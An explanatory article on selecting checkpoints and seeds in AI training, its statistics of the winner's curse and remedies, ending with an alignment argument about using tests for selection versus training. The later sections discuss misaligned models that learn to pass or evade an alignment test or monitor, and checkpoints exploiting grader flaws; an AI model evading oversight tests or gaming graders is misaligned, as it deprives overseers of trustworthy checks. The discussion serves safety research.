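# Selection of checkpoints and random seeds within AI training runs

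## How one training effort produces many models

In checkpoint and seed selection, AI developers score several trained versions of a model and keep one. The versions come from the same training effort but differ in the random numbers they started from, the settings developers used, or how long they had been trained when developers saved them. The choice affects what the finished system can do and how it behaves, but unlike training, it doesn't change the versions themselves.

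### Gradient descent and the stages of training

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A modern language model has billions of them. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds the network a batch of examples, which for a language model are mostly stretches of text whose next word or word fragment (a "token") the network has to predict. The program then computes the loss, a number that is high when the predictions are poor, and uses it to compute the gradient, which gives how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. In a method called gradient descent, the program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models for 143,000 such steps, with 1,024 sequences of text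 in each.

A run is one execution of a training procedure, from its starting weights to its end. Large language models usually need several runs in a row, each starting from weights that an earlier run produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents this sequence for six models. In pretraining, the largest model learned to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Mid-training continued this on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. The next stage was post-training, which shapes a model's behavior through examples, preferences or rewards. The team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behavior more likely.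 They then merged the five into one model and finished by training it on worked demonstrations. The team released 380 saved copies of the weights and the logs of 58 training runs for the six models combined.

Pretraining takes most of the computing power, so developers can seldom repeat it at full size. Post-training takes less, so developers make many full-size versions at that stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for a model with 32 billion weights. Pretraining and the two stages after it took about 47 days. The team ran the first of those two stages, mid-training, twice in parallel and the second once. Post-training took about nine days, during which the team ran every stage several times with different settings.

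### Seeds, checkpoints and hyperparameters

A computer produces "random" numbers from a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. In training, the seed mainly determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Van der Wal's team used ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and each new seed changed both the initial weights and the data order.

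A seed controls different things depending on the code, and researchers sometimes find out late what theirs controlled. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, the seed set the initial weights but did not affect the data shuffling. All three runs saw the same examples in the same order, so the paper treats the spread it measured as a lower bound. The true spread may not be much wider. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the two sources of randomness, with five small language models for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five models give only a rough estimate, but either kind of randomness alone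 seems to scatter the results almost as widely as both together.

A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of the weights saved during a run. Checkpoints let developers resume a crashed run, and they are also usable models, each trained a little longer than the last. Developers choose how many to save. The *PolyPythias* runs saved 154 each, bunched near the start and then one every thousand steps. *PragReST* (2026), a project that trains language models to grasp implied meaning, saves one after every step of its reinforcement learning.

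O'Reilly's *Hyperparameter Optimization* defines hyperparameters as the settings that gradient descent does not learn. Examples include the number of layers in the network and the learning rate, which governs how far the weights move at each step. If the learning rate is too high, the steps overshoot, and if it is too low, the model barely learns. A seed is also a hyperparameter by this definition, but it differs from the others in whether developers can reuse what they learn. They can apply what they learn about good learning rates to other models, and the K2 Team set theirs by a rule fitted across model sizes. But there is no reason to expect a seed that did well in one project to do well in the next.

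Any seed, checkpoint or hyperparameter variant among which developers make a choice is a candidate.

### Why a score used for choosing stops being neutral

Practitioners conventionally divide their data into three parts. They run gradient descent on the training data, compare candidates on the validation data, and use the test data only at the end, to measure how good the chosen model is. People often mix up the last two names, and developers often use a benchmark called a "test" to choose among candidates. It is safer to classify a result by how developers used it. A selection score is an evaluation result that developers use to choose among candidates. A held-out score is a result on data that played no part in training or in the choice.

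The reason for keeping them apart is statistical. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains that a score on fresh data is a valid estimate of a model's accuracy because the model does not depend on that data. Once developers use the same data to tune a hyperparameter or decide when to stop training, the model does depend on it. Suppose ten checkpoints would each answer 70 percent of all possible questions correctly. On a validation set of 300 questions, their scores will typically miss 70 by two or three points in either direction, purely because of which questions happened to be included. A developer who keeps the highest scorer will very probably report more than 70 for a model that is no better than the other nine. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It gets worse when developers use the scores to decide what to try next, because each new attempt then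 builds on chance results from the same 300 questions.

Selecting a run's best-scoring checkpoint can produce an apparent gain that almost disappears on other questions. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, repeatedly split the evaluation questions for 75 completed post-training runs into halves and used one half to pick each run's best-scoring checkpoint. On that half, the selected checkpoint beat the run's final checkpoint by an average of 1.33 percentage points. On the other half, it beat the final checkpoint by 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

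Developers can avoid the problem by selecting checkpoints on a separate set of questions. *PragReST* generates a new selection set, discards anything that overlaps with the training data, and picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on that set before running the published benchmarks. This prevents a checkpoint from being chosen because it got lucky on the benchmark questions, but it doesn't protect against flaws in the grader. The program that grades the selection set also assigned rewards during training, so a checkpoint that learned to exploit a flaw in it would score well on the new questions too.

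### A worked example: 120 candidates

Suppose a team is post-training a model and is unsure which learning rate to use. It tries 3 learning rates and, because results vary by chance, repeats each with 4 seeds, for a total of 12 runs. Each run saves 10 checkpoints, which gives 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 candidates. The team scores all of them on one validation set, keeps the one with the best score, and deletes or sets aside the other 119. Saving extra checkpoints from each run takes more storage and evaluation time but no additional training.

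*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a sweep of 120 runs on a small artificial memory task. The runs covered three types of model and varied the learning rate, its schedule and the seed, and the paper reports the best run for each type. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, reports that performance varied noticeably with the seed at both model sizes tried, and its developers kept the best single run at each size.

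The 120 models in the example are not independent, because checkpoints of one run share nearly all of their history, and late in training each step changes little. Van der Wal and colleagues compared models' answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models give identical answers and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Toward the end of a run, successive checkpoints agreed more and more with the run's final answers. Kappa between models of the same size from different seeds stayed at about 0.5. The pool is therefore equivalent to between 12 and 120 independent draws, and probably much nearer 12 if the ten checkpoints all come from the last stretch of training.

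Even the 12 runs are related. They all learn from the same data, and the three runs that share a seed start with identical weights if the code initializes them from scratch. In post-training, most of the weights usually come from the previous stage, so the seed mostly changes the order of the data. The learning rate can improve or worsen 40 candidates at once. If one of the three rates is badly wrong, none of its 40 candidates is a contender, and the team is choosing among the other 80.

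Checkpoints from a single run can also differ in performance. In Chang's 75 runs, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points. Part of that gap is noise from the finite set of questions, but a team that kept a checkpoint at random would run some risk of keeping a weaker one.

### Choosing a model and training a model

Gradient descent changes weights in a direction it computes from the loss, while selection only determines which finished weights are kept. The winning checkpoint in the example has exactly the same weights as it did before it was scored.

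Developers can select models using almost any score. Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with small changes in the weights, but a developer choosing between two finished models needs only some way of preferring one, such as a pass or fail on a practical task or a colleague's opinion. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) make this point about their own selection measure in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. The measure need not be differentiable or be the quantity that gradient descent optimizes, though they add that the two ought to be correlated.

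Population-based training alternates between gradient descent and selection: several models train at once, and from time to time altered copies of the strong ones replace the weak ones. Ordinary development also alternates between the two, but more slowly. For two of its smaller models, the K2 Team started the coding specialist from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics, because that worked better than starting from the mid-trained model. Gradient descent then continued from the chosen weights, including any other traits they happened to encode. When a developer selects at each of four stages, the candidates at every later stage all descend from earlier winners.

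Developers sometimes also average the weights of several checkpoints, which produces a model that did not occur in any run. The K2 Team did this with the last pretraining checkpoints of five of its six models. The *Tulu 3* developers tried averaging across seeds, found the best average about as good as the best single run, and kept the single run. Averaging reduces the need to pick a single best model, but developers still have to decide which checkpoints to include.

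### Three questions, and the evidence for each

How much the choice among the 120 models matters in practice depends on three things. The first is how different the models are, since it hardly matters which one developers keep if they are near copies of one another. The second is how far anyone can trust the winning model's score. The third is which other traits developers select along with a high score, because they keep the whole model, including traits that nobody measured.

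*Paritok-4B* (2026) shows how the third question comes up in a small project. Its developers trained a model to shorten the material that a coding assistant has to read, and compared the last five checkpoints. The final checkpoint came closest to the wording of the larger model it was learning from, but it was the worst of the five at compressing and the least likely to drop material it should have dropped. A team that scored only similarity to the larger model's wording would have released that checkpoint.

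Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Theory can predict how far the best of many noisy scores will overstate the truth, but only if researchers know how noisy the scores are and how similar the candidates are. Repeated training runs can measure both, but they are expensive, so *PolyPythias* stops at 410 million weights, a tiny model by current standards, and applying its results to commercial systems requires extrapolation. Experiments in which researchers select a candidate and then test it on new data come closest to selection in practice, though the researchers build the pool of candidates for the experiment. Audits of published scores cover commercial models, but the auditors usually can't see the candidates that were rejected.

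The main evidence of how developers choose which model to release is their own documents, which can leave out the deciding facts. The *Paritok-4B* developers, for example, released the checkpoint from step 2,000 because it was the only one that passed four trials on real workloads. They warn that a reader who repeats the comparison from the published numbers will choose the checkpoint from step 2,200 instead.

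## Theory: why the best score overstates the best model

The size of the winner's curse depends on how many candidates developers score, how much the candidates really differ, and how noisy the scores are.

### The derivation

Each of K candidates has a true quality, which is the score it would get on an endless supply of questions of the same kind. True quality varies among the candidates with a standard deviation of s. Developers can't see it. They see a measured score, which equals true quality plus noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of e. We assume for now that true quality and noise are both normally distributed (bell-shaped) and that each candidate's noise is independent of everything else.

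Variances of independent quantities add, so the measured scores have variance σ² = s² + e². The reliability, h² = s²/σ², is the share of that variance that comes from real differences between candidates. It ranges from 0, where the candidates are all equally good and chance alone determines their ranking, to 1, where the scores rank them perfectly.

Developers keep the candidate with the highest measured score. On average, that score is σκ above the average candidate's, where κ is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.57 for 120.

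How much of that lead is real? In this model, the best estimate of any candidate's true quality lies a fraction h² of the way from the average to its measured score. Developers picked the winner by looking only at scores, so the same estimate applies to the winner. On average, then:

- the winner's measured lead is σκ;
- its true lead is h²σκ;
- the overstatement is the rest, (1 − h²)σκ.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive this result for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. They equate it with the breeder's equation, R = h²S, from the genetics of farm animals. If a farmer breeds only from the heaviest animals, S is how far the parents' average weight exceeds the herd's, and R is how far their offspring's average exceeds it. Some of the parents were heavy only because they ate well, and their offspring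 don't inherit that. Similarly, a model's luck with particular questions doesn't carry over to new ones.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this overstatement the name that decision analysts use. The result doesn't require normal distributions. If every estimate is unbiased and a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, unless the estimates always identify the best option. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is κ for three draws, and all of it is overstatement.

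Real differences between the options reduce the optimizer's curse, but slowly. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) fixes a simulation error that had made the decline look faster. When the true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54, not 0.22 as the original paper reported. When they are two standard deviations apart, it is still 0.21.

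### A worked example with 16 candidates

Suppose a team compares 16 candidates whose true accuracies average 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. On a test of 500 randomly drawn questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205). So s = 1, e = 2, σ = √5 ≈ 2.24 and h² = 0.2. On average, the winner scores about 4 points above 70 percent, but its true accuracy is about 0.8 points above it.

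The table shows what happens when the team changes the number of candidates or questions. All leads are in percentage points.

| Candidates | Questions | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| 16 | 500 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 64 | 500 | 5.24 | 1.05 | 4.19 |
| 16 | 2,000 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 8,000 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |

Using four times as many questions halves the noise in each candidate's score. The winner is then a better model, even though its score is lower. Scoring 16 candidates on 2,000 questions takes the same 32,000 graded answers as scoring 64 candidates on 500, but it yields a better model and requires 48 fewer candidates.

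Selection is worthwhile even in the second row, where four-fifths of the reported lead is false. The team still gains 0.8 points on average over picking a candidate at random. The truly best of 16 candidates would be about 1.8 points above average, so choosing by a noisy score captures 45 percent of the gain from a perfect choice. That fraction is always the square root of the reliability.

An inflated score and a bad choice are therefore separate problems. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) defines both for randomized experiments such as website tests. It compares the winner's score with the winner's true value and with the true value of the best option available. The difference between these two gaps is the regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option. In the second row of the table, the winner's score is 3.2 points above its own true quality and 2.2 above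 that of the truly best candidate, so the regret is 1.0. Regret depends only on which candidate the team keeps, so correcting the winner's score afterward can't reduce it. Based on their simulations, Berman and colleagues recommend choosing the top scorer to keep regret low whenever the options differ.

Assuming a normal distribution makes the scores look more reliable than they are when a few candidates do very badly, which is common. Those candidates raise s, and with it h², without making the good candidates any easier to tell apart. Hu and Tang found that the model overstated reliability for this reason in some of their experiments, though its predictions were otherwise close. In the earlier example of 120 candidates, a badly chosen learning rate would have the same effect by ruining 40 of them.

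### When selection makes a model worse

The 0.8-point gain is relative to a random candidate from the same pool. But developers often have to decide whether to replace a model they already have. If most candidates are worse than the existing model, choosing whichever model scores higher can leave them with a worse one.

According to Hu and Tang, if noise is independent, developers should accept the best-scoring candidate only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a candidate relative to the existing model. μ is negative if candidates are worse on average. If they are 1 point worse on average, s is 1 and e is 2, the threshold is 4 points. Accepting any positive gain is optimal only if μ is zero.

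Repeating the mistake can steadily lower a model's quality even when every accepted change has a positive measured gain. Suppose each round produces four candidates that are all half a point worse than the current model, and developers score them on fresh questions with a noise of 2 points. At least one candidate will appear better than the current model in 87 percent of rounds. A team that accepts one such candidate each time will lose over 8 points in 20 rounds.

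A large enough search can also make the model worse when there is no existing model to replace. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a small classifier's hyperparameters on every one. They selected hyperparameters by cross-validation error, dividing the data into four parts, training on three, testing on the fourth, and rotating. The cross-validation error kept falling as the search continued. The true error, which they could compute because they had generated the data, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because the later steps were fitting the hyperparameters to chance patterns in each dataset's 64 examples.

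This is an empirical result, not a theorem, and the simple model above has no such turning point because it treats all candidates as equally promising draws. By contrast, a search that moves step by step toward better scores can leave the region where good settings lie. Cawley and Talbot also conclude that low variance is at least as important as lack of bias when choosing a selection score. Researchers had often valued cross-validation for being nearly unbiased, but a bias that adds the same amount to every candidate doesn't change their ranking, whereas noise can.

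### Shared errors and similar checkpoints

In the worked example, each candidate had independent noise. In practice, all candidates usually answer the same questions, and a set that happens to be easy raises all their scores. Hu and Tang therefore split the noise into a shared error and a separate error for each candidate. The shared error can't change the ranking, so only the separate error belongs in the formulas for the winner's lead.

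The separate error depends on how often candidates disagree. If two equally good candidates are tested on n questions, and exactly one of them is right on a fraction q of those questions, the variance of the separate error is q/(2n). Two unrelated models that are each right 70 percent of the time differ on 42 percent of questions, which gives the 2 points of noise in the example. But models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes. Van der Wal's team found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 between seeds. If that also held for right and wrong answers, two candidates would differ on only 21 percent of questions, and half of the noise variance would be shared. The winner among 16 would then have a measured lead of about 3.1 points and a true lead of 1.0, compared with 4.0 and 0.8 for unrelated models.

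Shared error thus makes the choice more reliable and the measured lead more accurate, but it remains in the absolute score. A reported score of 74 percent could be a point or two too high or too low because of the question set, and comparing the candidates with each other can't reveal this.

Neighboring checkpoints have similar true quality and similar errors in their scores. If both correlate at 0.9 between any two checkpoints, all the leads shrink to √0.1, or about 0.32, of their original size. In the 16-candidate example, the measured lead drops to 1.25 points and the true lead to 0.25, so selecting among such similar checkpoints has little benefit and causes little overstatement.

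The problem is worse when a run's checkpoints have become equally good but still differ in which questions they get right. Then s is close to zero but e is not, so nearly all of the winner's lead is false. In Chang's 75 post-training runs, which resemble this case, the selected checkpoints' advantage almost disappeared on other questions.

Adding candidates raises κ only slowly. The 120 candidates in the earlier example amount to somewhere between 12 and 120 independent draws, which puts κ between 1.63 and 2.57. An error in s or e would usually distort the estimate more than uncertainty about the effective number of draws.

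### Reusing one evaluation set for many rounds

When developers fix the candidates in advance, standard theory bounds the error in their scores. The probability that any of K scores is off by more than ε on n questions is at most 2K·exp(−2ε²n). With 500 questions and 95 percent confidence, the error is at most 6.1 points for a single candidate and 9.2 points for any of 120. This limit grows with the square root of log K, which increases by a factor of only 1.7 when the number of candidates goes from 10 to 1,000.

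The bound fails once developers look at the scores before deciding what to try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on a machine learning competition in which participants submit answers to yes-or-no questions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits k sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. Each set kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. The final submission scores well on the leaderboard but is still only 50 percent accurate on new questions. The inflation in its score grows like √(k/n), so a hundredfold increase in submissions multiplies it by ten.

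Each decision that developers base on a score passes some information about the evaluation set into the next model, even if they don't intend it. One defense is to release less information. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. The announced best can then change only a limited number of times, which limits how many different histories of scores a participant could see. For k submissions scored on n examples, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the announced best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however participants choose their submissions. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even for submissions fixed in advance, which leaves a gap between the two bounds.

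Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, protect a reusable holdout set with an algorithm called Thresholdout. Developers submit models without seeing the holdout data, and the algorithm compares each model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout set. If the difference is below a threshold, for example about one percentage point, the algorithm returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout data. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget. The threshold is also slightly random, and the algorithm stops returning scores when the budget reaches zero.

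Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer before that point is close to the truth, however developers choose their models. The number of models can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the budget for overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. The proof uses differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any single example barely changes the probabilities of the algorithm's answers.

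These theorems describe how error grows, but they guarantee little on a benchmark of a few hundred questions. With 500 questions and 100 submissions, the upper bound on the Ladder's error is about 28 points and the lower bound for any method is about 10, ignoring constants. Thresholdout's theorem, which does state its constants, requires a holdout set of about 5.5 million examples to guarantee 100 answers to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence, even with a budget of one. Real developers should do much better than these worst cases, because the proofs also cover deliberate attackers.

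Ordinary behavior also provides some of the Ladder's protection. Blum and Hardt note that an analyst who checks only whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect running the algorithm by hand. Hu and Tang describe a related mechanism, lock-in. A current model that won partly by luck has an inflated score on the reused set, and every challenger has to beat that score. This may lead to real improvements being rejected. It may also slow the build-up of luck, but it doesn't prevent it. In Hu and Tang's loops, the inflation of the current model's score grew over the first rounds, and scores on small reused sets ended well above held-out accuracy.

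### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to score the winner once on a fresh test set. The result is unbiased but still noisy. If the winner and a rival differ on 21 percent of questions, measuring the gap between them with a standard error of 0.4 points takes about 13,000 questions. A smaller set can remove the bias but still leave each estimate imprecise. Hu and Tang found errors of about 6 points with 64 unused items. If the team picks another candidate because the result is disappointing, it has used the test set for selection, and the set is no longer fresh.

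Sample splitting creates a fresh set from the existing questions by choosing on one half and scoring the winner on the other. Choosing on fewer questions leads to a worse choice. In the 16-candidate example, using 250 questions instead of 500 lowers the winner's true lead from 0.79 points to 0.59. Some researchers then swap the halves and average the results, which is called cross-fitting, so that every question is used for both choosing and scoring. The winner may differ between halves, so the average describes the selection procedure rather than one particular model.

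Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, recommend cross-validating the whole search, which means repeating it for each split of the data. This works for the small statistical models they studied, but for a language model it would mean running post-training several times. They also found that averaging the predictions of all candidates, weighted by how probable each candidate is, generally predicted better than any single selected model, though users would have to run every candidate.

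Sample splitting corrects for luck in the choice but not for systematic error in the measurement. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could raise employment above the level under random assignment. A common method in that field, which estimates a policy's benefit using a statistical model of how people would have fared elsewhere, still gave estimated gains of about 60 percent. They also prove that such false gains can survive sample splitting, because a policy can benefit from biases present in both halves of the data. Counting a model's correct answers on new questions avoids this problem, but using a learned grader that consistently favors a certain style of answer can reintroduce it.

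Shrinkage uses all the questions to choose the winner, then reduces the winner's lead. With a reliability of 0.2, a lead of 3.95 points becomes 0.79. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version, which starts with a prior distribution for the candidates' true values, updates it with the scores, and chooses the candidate with the highest updated estimate. If every score is equally noisy, the ranking stays the same, but if some scores are noisier than others, the winner can change. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, one candidate scores 6 points above average on 100 questions, and another scores 3 points above average on 2,000. Shrinkage reduces the first lead to about 1 point and the second to about 2.4, so the second candidate is chosen.

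Deciding how much to shrink the scores is difficult. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that explains Smith and Winkler's solution, objects that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Developers can estimate s² from the scores by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance, but a small pool gives a poor estimate. In the 16-candidate example, the observed variance would average 5 with a standard error of 1.8. Subtracting a noise variance of 4 leaves 1 ± 1.8, which is compatible with candidates that don't differ at all and with a spread well above the true one. Records of earlier projects may give a better estimate.

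Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the overstatement by resampling. They repeatedly draw m questions at random from the full set of N, with m smaller than N and repeats allowed, and rank all the models on each draw. They subtract each winner's score on the full set from its score on the draw, average these differences, and multiply by √(m/N) to adjust for the smaller sample. Each draw uses the same questions for every model, which preserves the errors that models share. The method draws fewer than N questions because ordinary resampling is unreliable when models are nearly tied, which is also when the overstatement is largest. On 14 public benchmarks, the estimated corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

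Xu and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed set of models that fall into groups of exactly equal quality with clear gaps between the groups, so it doesn't cover developers who keep tuning on the same questions. It does give a rule for how large a benchmark should be. If 16 tied models score about 70 percent with independent errors, the benchmark needs about 6,600 questions to keep the winner's expected overstatement below 1 point, and four times as many to keep it below half a point.

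The zoom correction, from Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), gives a range for the winner's true quality instead of a single corrected number. In the example, an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval would be the score plus or minus 3.9 points, which is too narrow for a winner. The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, widens the interval to plus or minus 5.9 points so that it covers all 16 candidates at once. That is wider than necessary if most of them had no realistic chance of winning. The zoom correction considers possible sets of true values and, for each one, assigns almost all of its allowed error to candidates close to the top. The resulting interval approaches the ordinary one when the winner is far ahead, and it is never wider than an interval that would cover every candidate. It usually extends further below the winner's score than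 above it.

Zrnic and Fithian prove that the interval contains the winner's true quality at least 95 percent of the time, regardless of how the candidates' errors depend on one another. The method requires a valid limit on the likely size of each candidate's error. Conditional methods, which correct for the fact that this particular candidate won, can give far wider intervals when several candidates have similar scores.

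A correction that removes bias can also make an estimate less precise. Berman and colleagues warn that the extra variance may hide a real improvement when a team has to show that the winner beats an existing version. In their simulations, no correction was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting removed bias best when the options were similar, and the uncorrected score did best when they were far apart.

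In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) propose that researchers instead report the expected best validation score as a function of the number of tries, estimated from all their runs. If N runs have scores v₁ to v_N in ascending order, the estimate for n tries is the sum of each vᵢ multiplied by (i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ. Four runs that scored 68, 69, 70 and 73 give an expected best of 70 for one try, 71 for two and 72 for four. The last figure is below the observed 73 because the formula allows the same run to be drawn more than once, so four tries can miss the best run.

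Such a curve lets readers compare two methods at the same number of tries, so a method doesn't look better merely because its developers ran it 100 times and the competitor 5 times. The extra work is mostly record-keeping, since researchers have to save and publish the scores of runs they would otherwise discard. But the numbers on the curve are still selection scores, so the winner's curse applies to them unless researchers also score the chosen model on new data.

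## Theory: how picking a model differs from training it

Besides causing the winner's curse, which is an error in a score, selection changes which model developers end up with. But the selected model can differ only to a limited extent from what training would have produced anyway. Some AI safety researchers argue that a flawed test therefore does less harm when developers use it to pick models than when they train on it.

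### How much information a choice carries

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of N candidates supplies at most log₂ N bits, which is 4 bits for 16 candidates and 6.9 for 120. Doubling the number of candidates raises this maximum by one bit.

*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) proves that the information in a choice also limits the winner's curse. Only information about the noise in the scores counts, so the amount is zero if the same candidate would win on any set of questions. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of e, the winner's average overstatement is at most e√(2I), where I is the information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For 16 equally good candidates, I is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the limit is 4.7 points and the actual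 average is 3.5.

Researchers can also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the distribution of the winner with that of a candidate drawn at random from the same source. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For the best of N independent draws, it is at most ln N − (N−1)/N nats, or about 1.8 nats for 16 candidates and 3.8 for 120.

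The formula comes from the winner's rank. Let u be a candidate's percentile, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, but the best of N draws is N·u^(N−1) times as likely to fall near u. At u = 1 this factor is N, which gives the term ln N. Most winners fall a little below the top, and averaging over their positions subtracts (N−1)/N.

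*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had treated it as exact. If candidates are either good or bad, and both kinds are equally common, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because once nearly every winner is good, further candidates change little. The proof was written for programs that generate several answers and keep the best, but the same mathematics applies to models if they are independent draws from one training procedure.

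The factor N also limits how much selection can favor a trait that nobody measured. If a fraction p of candidates have the trait, the selected model has it with probability at most Np. A hidden flaw that affects one model in 1,000 will therefore appear in the highest-scoring of 16 models at most 1.6 percent of the time, even if the flaw always raises the score.

### What the comparison with gradient descent leaves out

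Each step of gradient descent starts from the result of the last, so thousands of small, directed changes accumulate. Selection alone would need an enormous pool of models to achieve the same improvement. For example, a network that guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions gets them all right about once in 10³⁰ tries.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared selecting among a language model's answers with training the model. Both methods used a "proxy" reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer, and a larger "gold" reward model stood in for the people themselves. Selection generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning trained the model to raise that score. Picking the best of 60,000 answers shifted the distribution of answers only about 10 nats from the original, measured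 by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further for a similar gain, and the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps.

But a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small effect. Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods, because a model may change a lot in ways unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behavior. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the proxy score kept rising. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal divergence, the results looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak gold score.

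The count of bits also doesn't reflect what the candidates are like. If half of them are dangerous, one bit is enough to separate them from the safe ones, but no amount of selection will produce a safe model if none of the candidates is safe.

### MacDermott's argument for testing instead of training

In March 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that using a test to reject models is very different from training models to pass it. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* restates his argument, which concerns alignment, meaning whether a model has the aims its developers intended.

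MacDermott imagines developers with a list of training ideas. A random idea from the list produces an aligned model 10 percent of the time. The developers also have a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. However, the test is easy to get around, because any misaligned model that fails it has almost the same weights as a misaligned model that passes.

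Suppose the developers add a term to the loss that penalizes failing the test. Gradient descent then pushes the weights toward passing. The smallest change that makes a misaligned model pass leaves it misaligned but hides the problem, so training tends to produce that change. Nearly every model passes, and the proportion that are aligned stays near 10 percent. MacDermott presents this as likely, not proven, because the penalty could change training in other ways.

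Now suppose the developers keep the test out of training and run it once on each finished model. If a model fails, they discard it and try another random idea. Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives this figure because discarding a model does not make the next one better at evading the test.

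This procedure is threshold selection, in which developers keep the first candidate that passes. MacDermott compares it to finding a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. Most people who can translate it without warning speak French, but if a poster advertises the sentence and a prize in advance, anyone can look up the translation.

Since 18 of every 100 models pass, developers need 5.6 runs on average to get one that passes. At *Olmo 3*'s pace, repeating everything before post-training 5.6 times in sequence would take almost nine months. Repeating only post-training would take about seven weeks, but all the candidates would share the same pretrained weights.

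The benefit depends heavily on how many models are aligned to begin with and how well the test identifies them. MacDermott gives a weak case in which only 1 percent of models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely as a misaligned one to pass the test. Threshold selection then raises the chance of alignment from 1 percent to only about 2 percent.

Several weak tests could add up to a strong one if their errors were independent. In the weak case, a model that passed seven such tests would have a 56 percent chance of being aligned. In the original case, adding a second independent test would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50 percent to 90, but developers would need about 11 runs to get a passing model instead of 5.6. Real tests may share blind spots, and a second test would then add less.

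### When all the ideas fail together

MacDermott's calculation treats each new idea as an independent draw. Real training ideas often come from the same people and use similar data and methods, so if one fails for a deep reason, the others may fail too.

Suppose every idea on the list produces a misaligned model. Each model still has a 10 percent chance of passing the test. If developers keep trying ideas, the probability that at least one model passes within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. That model would be misaligned despite passing a fairly accurate test.

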